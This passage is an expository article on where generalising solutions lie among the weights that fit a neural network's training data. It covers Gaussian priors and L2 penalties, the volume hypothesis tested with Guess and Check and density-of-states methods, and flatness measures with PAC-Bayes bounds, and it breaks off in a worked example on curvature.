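# Where generalising solutions lie among the weights that fit the training data, and whether a better prior than an isotropic Gaussian can be designed

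## What is a solution set, and what does a prior on weights do?

A neural network is a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. The training loss measures how far off the outputs are. For numerical answers, it is usually the sum of the squared errors, which is zero when the network reproduces every training answer exactly. Most modern networks are overparametrised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data. As a result, many weight settings, usually infinitely many, reach the lowest possible loss, and together they make up the solution set.

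People train a network so that it will give right answers on new inputs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish the error rate on the training sample from the "true risk", the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source. Anyone can compute the training error, but nobody can compute the true risk directly, because the source is unknown. A generalising solution is a member of the solution set that also has low true risk. Fit alone cannot identify one, because functions that match a finite sample perfectly can disagree on every other input.

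In real networks, the solution set includes weights that generalise badly, and ordinary training can reach them. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. From a random start, plain stochastic gradient descent (which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples) reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 84.8% on the test images. In a second run, they first made the network memorise randomly labelled copies of the training images, then switched to the true labels. This run also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 56.0%.

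Researchers have looked for ways to distinguish solutions that generalise from those that don't by where they lie among the possible weights. Solutions that generalise might lie where the loss is flat, in especially large regions, or where the weights are close to zero. If so, a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights chosen before training, might favour them.

### The shape of the solution set

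Each number that the network must reproduce gives one equation that the weights must satisfy. With d weights and n examples, each with b output numbers, there are bn equations, which leaves d − bn directions in which the weights can change while still fitting the data. Cooper (2020) proves this count in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* for networks with smooth activation functions and squared loss. After at most an arbitrarily small change to the data, the solution set is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension d − bn. This surface is generally curved, but in a linear model it is flat, which makes the algebra easy enough to do by hand.

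Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, uses a linear model small enough to draw. It has three weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. Its only training example is the input (1,1,1) with target 3, so the training loss is

(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 3)²

and the solution set is the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3. Three weights and one equation leave two free directions.

Two points on this plane are (1,1,1) and (3,0,0). Suppose the true rule is addition, so the right answer for the new input (1,2,3) is 6. The weights (1,1,1) give 6, and are right for every other input too, but the weights (3,0,0) give 3. Now suppose the true rule is y = 3x₁ instead. The training example does not change, because three times one is still 3, so the loss and the plane don't change either. But the right answer for (1,2,3) is now 3, and the weights that are right for every input are (3,0,0).

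| Weights | Training loss | Sum of squared weights | Output on (1,2,3) | Error if the rule is addition | Error if the rule is y = 3x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| (3,0,0) | 0 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The point (1,1,1) is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. It generalises under one rule and fails under the other, although the training data are identical. No property of the training loss around a point can therefore guarantee that the point generalises. Location can still be a useful guide, but only if the weights that implement the rules people want networks to learn tend to lie in particular places, which needs evidence. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection to explanations that treat low norm as a kind of simplicity. Classical learning theory has theorems that link the simplicity of a whole class of models to generalisation.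 They argue that no such theorem applies to the low norm of a single model, and that calling low norm "simplicity" hides this. The three-weight example supports them, since a theorem that assumed nothing about the true rule would have to hold in both columns of the table.

Flatness does not distinguish the two points either. A step of length t within the plane leaves the loss at zero, and a step of length t at right angles to the plane raises it to 3t². This holds at every point of the plane because the second derivatives of the loss depend on the training inputs, not the weights. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, likewise trace local sensitivity in linear models to the matrix of inputs. Flatness could distinguish solutions only in networks with several layers, where curvature can differ between solutions because the weights multiply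 one another.

### From a Gaussian prior to an L2 penalty

Something other than the data has to choose among the points of the plane. A prior is a probability distribution over weights chosen before the data arrive. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes it as one way to build a soft preference into a model: every solution stays available, but some start with more weight than others. The usual choice is the isotropic Gaussian prior, under which every weight independently follows a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation τ. Writing ‖w‖² for the sum of squared weights, its density is proportional to

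exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²).

The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers given a setting of the weights. A common assumption is that each answer equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior and rescales the product so that it sums to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) solution is the weight setting with the highest posterior density.

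Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log posterior = (training loss) / 2σ² + ‖w‖² / 2τ² + a constant.

The highest posterior density is at the weights that make this sum smallest. Multiplying through by 2σ² does not move the minimum, so the MAP solution minimises

training loss + λ‖w‖², with λ = σ²/τ².

The added term is the L2 penalty, one of the oldest devices in machine learning. Under plain gradient descent it shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, which is why practitioners also call it weight decay. The correspondence is exact: a narrower prior means a stronger penalty, and noisier data do too. (Authors scale the terms differently. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, leave the negative log-likelihood as it is, which makes the coefficient 1/(2τ²).)

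In the three-weight example, the penalised minimum is at (a,a,a) with a = 3/(3 + λ). For λ = 0.1, a is about 0.97, which puts the point slightly off the plane, and as λ shrinks towards zero the point moves to (1,1,1). A vanishing L2 penalty therefore selects the minimum-norm solution. This is a common way to choose among solutions that fit exactly, according to *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026). With τ = 1, the prior density at (1,1,1) is e³ (about 20) times that at (3,0,0).

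A different Gaussian prior gives a different answer. Suppose w₁ has prior variance 100 while the other two weights keep variance 1. The point of highest density on the plane is then roughly (2.94, 0.03, 0.03), whose output on (1,2,3) is 3.09. This prior works well if the rule is y = 3x₁ but badly if the rule is addition. Wilson gives a less artificial example, a high-order polynomial whose coefficients are penalised more for higher powers of x. When the data fall on a straight line, many wiggly curves fit them perfectly, but the line has the lowest penalty. According to Wilson, generalisation depends on the distribution over functions that a prior on weights induces. How to choose a good prior is still an open question, as Miani (2026) acknowledges in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, a doctoral thesis on uncertainty in neural networks.

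### The posterior on the plane

The MAP solution is only the peak of the posterior. In the three-weight example, we can find the whole posterior by splitting the weights into a part along the direction (1,1,1) and a part parallel to the plane. These parts are independent under the prior because an isotropic Gaussian has the same spread in every direction. If the training answer contains no noise, the example fixes the first part and doesn't constrain the second. The posterior is therefore a Gaussian within the plane, centred at (1,1,1), with the same standard deviation τ as the prior in each of the plane's two directions.

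Miani gives the general result for linear models with Gaussian noise. The inverse of the posterior covariance is the inverse of the prior covariance plus a term from the data, and the data term is zero in every direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged. With noise of variance σ², the three-weight posterior has variance 1/(1/τ² + 3/σ²) at right angles to the plane. Reducing the noise shrinks this variance but doesn't change the variance within the plane.

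This width makes predictions vary across posterior draws. With τ = 1, the output on (1,2,3) has mean 6 and standard deviation √2, about 1.4, while every draw gives exactly 3 on the training input. If the true rule is addition, the average over many draws is right, but any one draw is likely to be off by roughly 1.4.

Something similar happens in real networks. Kobialka and colleagues replaced a network near a good solution with its linear approximation and got the same result, that the posterior variance equals the prior variance along directions that do not affect the fit. They then sampled posteriors, with up to ten million draws for one network, and found that in overparametrised networks the distribution of a single weight often looks much like its prior. This "prior conformity" is clearest in the middle layers, while weights in the first and last layers often depart from it. The data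 still influence the network, since the weights are correlated in intricate ways even where each one, taken alone, looks like a draw from the prior.

### Where the peak is and where the mass is

A Gaussian prior has its highest density at zero, which makes it tempting to say that the prior expects small weights. With many weights this is misleading. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, and in d dimensions the volume of a thin shell at distance r from the origin grows like r to the power d − 1. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the probability of lying at distance r is therefore proportional to

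r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2),

which peaks at √(d − 1). *SunBURST* (2026), which presents a method for computing Bayesian evidence, gives the peak radius as 3.0 for 10 dimensions and 31.6 for 1,000, while the thickness of the shell stays at about 0.71 in both. Almost no draw comes from anywhere near the origin. The same reasoning applies to a posterior over weights, and *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) warns for this reason that a MAP estimate is usually a poor summary of a high-dimensional posterior. *Bayesian inference* (2024) puts it in terms of typicality: random draws are unlikely to resemble the mode.

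For a linear model the gap has a simple formula. Take d weights with an isotropic Gaussian prior of variance τ², and n noiseless training examples whose inputs are linearly independent. A posterior draw is the minimum-norm solution plus a random step within the solution set. The solution set has d − n free directions, and the step has variance τ² in each of them. Because the step is at right angles to the minimum-norm solution, the squared lengths add:

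expected ‖w‖² of a draw = ‖w‖² of the minimum-norm solution + (d − n)τ².

In the three-weight example with τ = 1, this gives 3 + 2 = 5, and the gap is modest. With a million weights, a thousand examples and a prior standard deviation of 0.01, the second term is 999,000 × 0.0001 = 99.9. If the minimum-norm solution has norm 1, a typical draw has norm √100.9, or about 10. The standard deviation of the norm is only about 0.007, so draws with norm 1 essentially never occur. The posterior density is about e^499,500 times higher at the minimum-norm solution than at a typical draw, but there is so much more volume further out that nearly all draws land there. A draw from the prior, before any data, also has norm of about 10, so fitting a thousand examples barely changes the typical length of the weight vector.

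An L2 penalty and a draw from the matching posterior therefore produce very different weights, although they start from the same prior. Evidence that small-norm solutions generalise is not evidence that draws from a Gaussian posterior do, or vice versa. The part of a new input that is a combination of training inputs contributes the same amount to the output under every solution. On the remainder, a draw adds a random error with standard deviation τ times the remainder's length. Averaging over many draws removes this error in a linear model, where the posterior mean and the MAP solution coincide.

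In a nonlinear network, averaging does not always remove it. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. The first-layer weights on those pixels multiply zero throughout training, so the data don't constrain them. The MAP solution sets them near zero, while a posterior draw takes them at random from the prior. If noise lights up the corners at test time, the random weights pass it on to the rest of the network. The paper also reports that on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, the average over posterior draws scored 44% and the MAP solution 69%. On the ordinary test photographs, which resemble the training data, the average over draws was ahead by more than five percentage points.

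## Do solutions drawn at random generalise?

In the three-weight linear model, a typical posterior draw generalises worse than the minimum-norm solution if the rule is addition. Random draws could still do well in networks with several layers, where many weight settings compute the same function and some functions occupy far more of the weight space than others. The volume hypothesis is that most of the solution set, measured by volume or prior probability, generalises well.

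To state it precisely, fix a prior P over weights and a tolerance ε for the true risk. The hypothesis is about the fraction

P(no training mistakes, and true risk above ε) / P(no training mistakes),

and it holds for a given network and task if this fraction is small. "No training mistakes" refers to classification. A small change of weights usually flips no training label, so the weights that classify every example correctly fill regions with real volume. When a network must reproduce exact numbers, the solution set is a surface with no volume, and the definition needs some slack. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, accepts any network whose outputs fall within a small distance of the right answers.

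The weak form of the hypothesis is that a typical solution does much better than chance. The strong form is that a typical solution does about as well as one found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). If the strong form is true, the training method has only a minor influence on generalisation.

An early hint came from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, who trained one image network with 11 gradient methods and two methods that do not follow the gradient. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model. But each of these methods starts somewhere and moves step by step, so all of them might share a bias that a random draw lacks. Guess and Check removes the movement altogether:

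1. Draw every weight from the prior.
2. Run the network on the training examples.
3. If it gets any example wrong, throw the weights away and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise keep the network and measure its accuracy on test examples.

The result is an exact draw from the prior restricted to the solution set, so the average test accuracy over many such networks describes the typical solution. But this method takes many attempts. A classifier that guesses uniformly at random labels 32 two-class examples correctly about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and 600 ten-class examples about once in 10^600. Real networks don't match these rates exactly, but the number of attempts they need also grows exponentially with the number of examples.

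### Why a random draw might generalise

Berchenko considers all the functions that sort black-and-white images into two classes. The vast majority of those that fit a sample are right only about half the time on other images, so a function drawn uniformly at random from those that fit will almost certainly be useless. Drawing weights uniformly does not give every function the same probability, so the same conclusion does not follow.

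*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a bound on the number of training examples. Let p be the probability that a single draw from the prior computes the target function, that is, gives the right answer on every input. Guess and Check needs about 1/p draws on average to find the target function, and it stops earlier if another function fits the training data first. It therefore chooses from roughly 1/p functions, all drawn without using the training data.

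A function with true risk above ε gets N independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is below e^(−εN). The probability that any bad function on the list fits by luck is then at most about

(1/p) · e^(−εN),

which is small once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε. The full lemma, which allows for the random length of the list, guarantees a true risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

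N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of p, it requires far fewer examples than a tiny p might suggest. If p is 2^−1000, about 7,000 examples are enough for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, and making p a million times smaller adds only 138 examples. Guess and Check would never finish in practice, since it might need 2^1000 draws, but the bound still describes how good the typical solution is.

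The remaining task is to show that p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow "teacher" network produces the correct labels. A wider network can copy the teacher by using its weights in a few of its own neurons and setting the outgoing weights of the rest to zero. The other neurons' incoming weights can then take any value, so a great many weight settings compute the same function.

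Suppose a network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output, and each weight takes one of four values, including zero. If a teacher with five hidden neurons exists, the network can copy it by matching 505 weights to the teacher's and setting the output weights of the other 995 hidden neurons to zero. This fixes 1,500 weights, so p is at least 4^−1500, and about 21,000 examples are enough for the same accuracy and confidence as before. A classical bound that counts all 101,000 weights requires about 1.4 million.

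Berchenko proves a similar result for random trees of AND and OR gates. If the smallest tree that computes a target function of n inputs has L gates, a random tree computes that function with probability at least ¼ · (8n)^−L. For images of 784 pixels and a million examples, Berchenko estimates that better-than-chance accuracy is guaranteed for targets that need up to the order of 350,000 gates. With the constants in the proof, the limit for a guarantee of 60% accuracy is about 58,000 gates.

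Both results assume that the target is easy for the model to express, and nobody has verified this for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match ResNet18's actual test error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, only if a teacher network with an eighth of ResNet18's channels and about 241,000 weights could label the photographs perfectly. They cannot check whether such a teacher exists, because training may fail to find it even if it does.

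For continuous weights, the proof covers only two-layer networks and requires the training examples to lie some distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. With ordinary Gaussian inputs, this distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the continuous bound was no better than the bound for rounded weights.

The bound also depends on how weights encode functions. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with programs written as fixed-length strings of bits, where the computer ignores everything after the first end marker. A 20-bit program in a 1,000-bit string leaves 980 bits free, so a random string produces it with probability 2^−20. If the prior instead gives every program the same probability, whatever its length, short programs lose this advantage and the guarantee largely disappears. Even where the guarantee applies, it only sets an upper limit on the number of examples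 that random solutions need. Gradient descent might need fewer, so the theory supports the weak reading, but the strong one has to be tested by experiment.

### Guess and Check against gradient descent

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the strong form of the volume hypothesis and tested it with Guess and Check. The experiments used LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to separate two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, given 2 to 32 training examples. LeNet can fit the training examples while misclassifying 10,000 test images, but Guess and Check rarely found such solutions, and its test accuracy was comparable to SGD's.

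In that comparison, Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the size of each layer's weights, because multiplying a layer's weights by a large number lowers the training loss by making the outputs larger, without changing any classification. They then compared random and trained networks only within bins of similar loss. In their conference slides, they acknowledge that SGD does much better without the bins, because most random solutions have higher losses. This is a serious concession because the volume hypothesis is about the typical random solution, and low-loss bins contain atypical ones.

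Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 make the outputs very large. By the time SGD classifies every training example correctly, the loss is tiny and the gradients almost vanish, so training stalls with the decision boundary close to the examples. With 16 training digits (zeros and sevens) and 2,000 networks per method, SGD from these weights averaged 83.6% on test images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. When SGD started from the smaller weights that practitioners normally use, its average rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy did not change, because rescaling a layer does not affect which class the network predicts.

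Peleg and Hein also replaced the normalisation, because dividing by the size of the weights distorts comparisons between networks of different widths. They divided instead by an estimate of the steepest rate at which the output changes with the input. As networks became wider, random solutions within a fixed bin of normalised loss seemed to improve under the old normalisation but got worse under the new one. They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which involves no normalisation.

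Another of their tests used SGD to continue training networks that Guess and Check had found, which already classified every training example correctly. Test accuracy improved in almost every case. SGD was moving from typical solutions to a part of the solution set that generalises better and occupies much less volume. The strong reading therefore fails in this setting, but the weak one is well supported, since 82.8% accuracy from 16 examples is far above the 50% expected by chance.

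### Counting solutions without guessing them

Peleg and Hein could not go beyond 32 examples, because guessing then takes too much computation. Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material that have a given energy and the ones that interest them are extremely rare. They call this count the density of states, and its logarithm the entropy. For a network, the corresponding quantity is g(A,Q), the number or volume of weight settings that get A training examples and Q test examples right. If g(A,Q) at perfect training accuracy has a sharp peak at some Q, a random solution will almost certainly have a test accuracy near that peak.

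*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) estimated this kind of quantity for a small network that separates points on a spiral. Among weights with zero training error, those with very high test accuracy filled the most volume. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four kinds of task, using molecular dynamics, which treats each weight as a particle on a line and simulates its motion. High-entropy states, which fill the most volume at a given training loss, generally did better on test data than networks trained by SGD. The journal version (2026) adds that the advantage is larger in narrower networks.

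This appears to contradict Peleg and Hein. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of training data explains the difference, and they test amounts in between. Their networks have binary weights, each either +1 or −1. The base network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. They compared it with a deeper network, with one more convolutional layer, and a wider one, with 128 hidden neurons instead of 64. Each network classified MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing into ten classes.

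Pakman and colleagues estimated g(A,Q) with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that learns to avoid places it has already visited often. It starts with the same estimate of g everywhere and repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (typically three to nine here) and measure the new training and test accuracy.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or with certainty if that ratio is above one. The walk therefore moves readily towards combinations that currently look rare.
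3. Multiply the estimate of g at the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to a count of visits.
4. When the visits are spread almost evenly over all combinations, replace f by its square root and reset the counts.

If one combination has a million times as many weight settings as another, an ordinary random walk visits it a million times as often. Wang–Landau raises the estimate for the common combination until the walk visits both equally often, when the ratio of the estimates is about a million. The algorithm stops when f is so close to one that further visits hardly change the estimates.

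To save time, Pakman and colleagues covered only networks with at most five training mistakes and a test accuracy within a window around the peak. They divided this window among several walkers that periodically exchanged weights. The longest run still took 645 hours. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of the typical random solution, full-batch gradient descent and SGD, in that order.

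| Data and network | 30 training examples | 300 training examples | 600 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
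| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

The typical random solution improves quickly with more data, and the distribution of solutions peaks more sharply around it. On MNIST, the gap between random solutions and gradient descent for the base network falls from 30.2 points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks with more data.

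Most of the narrowing happens between 30 and 300 examples, where every gap shrinks. Between 300 and 600, four of the twelve gaps widen, though by amounts within the spread between training runs. The choice of measure also matters, because any two accuracies that approach 100% must approach each other. At 30 examples, the base network's typical random solution makes 1.7 times as many mistakes on MNIST as gradient descent does, and at 600 examples it makes 2.2 times as many. This ratio also rises for the other two MNIST networks, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The random solution doesn't match either kind of gradient training in any of the 18 settings.

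Data size alone also seems unlikely to explain why the earlier experiments disagree. Yang and colleagues' MNIST test used 250 training images, within the range where Pakman and colleagues find that random solutions generalise much worse. Yang and colleagues' network for that test had 362 weights, and in one of their examples the high-entropy advantage faded as the width approached 1,000. Network size, or the difference between continuous and binary weights, may explain as much of the disagreement as the number of training examples.

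Every setting of N binary weights (±1) has the same sum of squares, N, so the experiment cannot show whether random solutions with smaller weights generalise better, or how draws from a Gaussian prior behave. It also doesn't test the mechanism in Buzaglo and colleagues' proof, which switches off surplus neurons with zero weights, because its weights are never zero. The experiment used only 600 examples, 1% of the full MNIST training set, and with more data the gap might close or level off.

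### Width and depth pull in different directions

If the architecture were the main reason random solutions generalise, changing it should have a consistent effect on how well they generalise. The results so far have been inconsistent.

| Work | Setting | Effect of more width on random solutions | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | LeNet, 2 to 32 examples | Better, within loss bins | Not compared |
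| Peleg and Hein | Three architectures, up to 32 examples | Almost none | Worse |
| Zhang | Small network, spiral data | Not compared | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Binary networks, 30 to 600 examples | Slightly better in five of six comparisons | Better in three, worse in three |

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) answer this question for matrix factorisation, a simpler model in which the network is a product of matrices and the task is to recover a whole table of numbers from a few measurements of it. They prove that Guess and Check generalises worse as the matrices become wider, eventually worse than gradient descent, and better as more matrices are multiplied together.

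A two-by-two table with rows (2, 4) and (3, ?) shows why. If the table has rank one, meaning that its rows are proportional, the missing number is 6. In a product of two very wide random matrices, every entry is a sum of many independent terms, and the entries behave like independent Gaussian variables. The three known numbers then give no information about the fourth, so Guess and Check fills it with a random number from a distribution centred on zero. Posterior draws in the three-weight linear model fail in the same way.

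In a product of many random matrices, by contrast, each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound until one direction dominates and the rows are nearly proportional. If such a product fits the three known numbers, its fourth number will usually be close to 6. Depth helps here because the true table has rank one. If the missing number were really 1, the deep model would still usually give a number close to 6.

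The bad effect of width need not carry over to image classifiers. A very wide random network gives similar outputs for similar images, so fitting one image provides information about others, whereas the entries of a wide matrix product have no such connection. This difference is consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that width leaves random image classifiers almost unchanged.

### Does training or architecture select the solution?

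The best-known argument that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture is in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (Mingard et al., 2021). The paper compares two probabilities for each function f that fits the training set. The first is the Bayesian probability, which is the prior probability of f divided by the total prior probability of all functions that fit. This is how often Guess and Check would return f. The second is how often SGD ends at f when it starts from different random weights. If the two roughly agree, SGD finds functions about as often as their volume would predict, and its own bias is a second-order correction.

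Later work supports part of this. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that learn functions of a few yes-or-no inputs. Combining each function's prior probability with how well it fit the data accurately predicted which functions SGD-trained networks learned. Berchenko goes further, concluding that gradient descent and Guess and Check produce the same distribution of functions in infinitely wide networks. This is not true in general, because training all the layers of such a network usually produces a different distribution from conditioning random weights on the data.

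Peleg and Hein, as well as Pakman and colleagues, object that the 2021 argument relies on infinite-width approximations that may not hold for practical networks. Peleg and Hein's starting-weight experiment is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Changing the scale of the starting weights did not affect the Guess and Check distribution, but it raised SGD's accuracy from 83.6% to 96.3%. SGD therefore cannot be sampling from that distribution at every scale, and at the scale used in practice it does much better than Guess and Check.

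Training can also do worse than volume would predict. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) applied the density-of-states method to such networks. They found a stronger high-entropy advantage than in earlier work, and argue that gradient methods "cool" the weights too fast and trap them in solutions that don't generalise. The starting point can also outweigh the effect of volume, as when SGD reached Liu and colleagues' 56% solution after first memorising random labels.

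On image tasks, solutions drawn at random already have far better test accuracy than chance, so the architecture seems to account for much of the gap between chance and good accuracy. Ordinary gradient training from a sensible initialisation usually improves accuracy further, by a large amount when there are few training examples. How much it adds with realistic networks and full datasets is unknown, because neither Guess and Check nor density-of-states methods have been scaled that far.

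### Is the hypothesis circular?

Pakman and colleagues themselves raise the more basic objection that volume, as a fundamental explanation, is either a tautology or ill-defined. They argue this because the training data alone do not determine which solutions generalise, as the two rules in the three-weight example showed.

The same reasoning can reverse the experimental results. If we keep the 16 training labels in Peleg and Hein's task of telling zeros from sevens, but swap the correct label of every image outside the training set, no volume changes. Yet SGD's accuracy falls from 96.3% to 3.7% and that of random solutions falls from 82.8% to 17.2%, so random solutions now beat SGD. The architecture and training data alone therefore cannot make the volume hypothesis true.

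The hypothesis can avoid circularity if it is a claim about a network and a task together. Each function's prior probability is fixed before anyone sees the data, and it can be high or low for the function that the task requires. In Buzaglo and colleagues' bound, ln(1/p) measures how well the prior matches the task. Test accuracy can then count against the claim, which would be impossible if the claim were a tautology. Pakman and colleagues found a test accuracy of 28.5% at 30 examples, which is a poor result for the strong reading.

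The hypothesis cannot by itself explain why real tasks suit the priors of neural networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that every learning algorithm fails on some possible source of data, and that guarantees based on a prior depend on an assumption about the problem. They also note that it is backwards to infer from the success of machine learning that the world is simple in the required way, because that simplicity was supposed to explain the success.

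## Do generalising solutions lie where the loss is flat?

Flatness is a property of a single solution, whereas the volume hypothesis concerns the whole set of solutions. A solution is flat if the training loss rises only a little when the weights change slightly. Since the 1990s, many researchers have believed that flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones. If they are right, anyone could recognise a generalising solution from the training data alone. This can only work in networks where weights multiply one another, as we saw with the three-weight linear model.

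### Measuring flatness

At a minimum of the training loss L the slope is zero, so the effect of a small step depends on the curvature. The Hessian, H, is the square table of the loss's second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. A small step v away from a minimum w gives a loss of about

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + ½ vᵀHv.

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The curvature is zero along directions that stay within the solution set. Four common measures each reduce the eigenvalues to a single number, and a higher number means a sharper solution.

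| Measure | Definition | Value near a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | Curvature in the steepest direction | λ_max |
| Trace | Sum of all the eigenvalues | tr(H) |
| Worst-case sharpness | Largest rise in loss within distance ρ | about ½ρ²λ_max |
| Average-case sharpness | Mean rise in loss when every weight receives Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ | about ½ρ² tr(H) |

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) derives the approximations in the last column in a more general form. The measures can rank two solutions differently. Suppose one solution has a curvature of 100 in one direction and is flat in every other, while a second has a curvature of 1 in each of 1,000 directions and is flat in the rest. The first is 100 times as sharp by the largest eigenvalue, but the second is ten times as sharp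 by the trace.

### Why a flat solution might generalise

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a model at a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, because rough values of the weights are good enough, and that a model with a short description has less room to memorise its data. If the curvature along one weight is h and we tolerate a rise of ε in the loss, that weight can be wrong by up to √(2ε/h). The number of bits it needs therefore grows like ½ log₂ h, so quadrupling the curvature adds one bit. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also argued that flatness alone does not ensure a short description, and that a minimum should be equally flat for every weight.

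The other argument uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem that limits the true risk of a randomised network. Choose a prior P over weights before seeing the data. After training, choose a second distribution Q, for example the trained weights plus some noise, and draw a fresh set of weights from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every Q satisfies

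average true risk ≤ average training error + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n ).

Both averages are over draws from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, and it measures how much Q differs from the prior P. If Q is the prior restricted to a region of prior probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p), which also appears in Buzaglo and colleagues' bound for random solutions.

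Flatness enters through the noise. Take a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and let Q add Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to each of the d trained weights. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ ‖w‖²/τ² + d·s²/τ² − d + 2d ln(τ/s) ].

Increasing the noise s makes the divergence smaller as long as s is below τ. A network at a flat minimum can take more noise than one at a sharp minimum before it makes training errors. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights with ‖w‖² = 1,000 and is trained on 50,000 examples, and take τ = 1 and δ = 0.05. The square-root term is 15.2 percentage points if the network still fits the training data with s = 0.1, and 21.5 points if it fits only with s up to 0.01.

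The guarantee applies only to the average over the noisy networks, and it depends on the size of the weights as well as on flatness. With a million weights of the same typical size and noise of 0.1, the square-root term rises to 480 percentage points, which makes the bound useless because no error rate exceeds 100%. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) likewise notes that the PAC-Bayes bounds for one well-known flatness-seeking method depend on the number of weights and may be vacuous in many cases.

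### One function, many curvatures

Consider a network with two weights that computes f(x) = a·b·x, and a single training example with input 1 and target 1. With the loss (ab − 1)²/2, the solution set is the curve ab = 1. Every point on it computes the same function, f(x) = x, and therefore generalises equally well. On this curve the Hessian is

[ b²  1 ]
[ 1  a² ]

Its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero, and the other equals the trace, a² + b².

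| a | b | Function | Non-zero curvature | Loss after adding 0.1 to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 2 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.5 | x | 4.25 | 0.02 |
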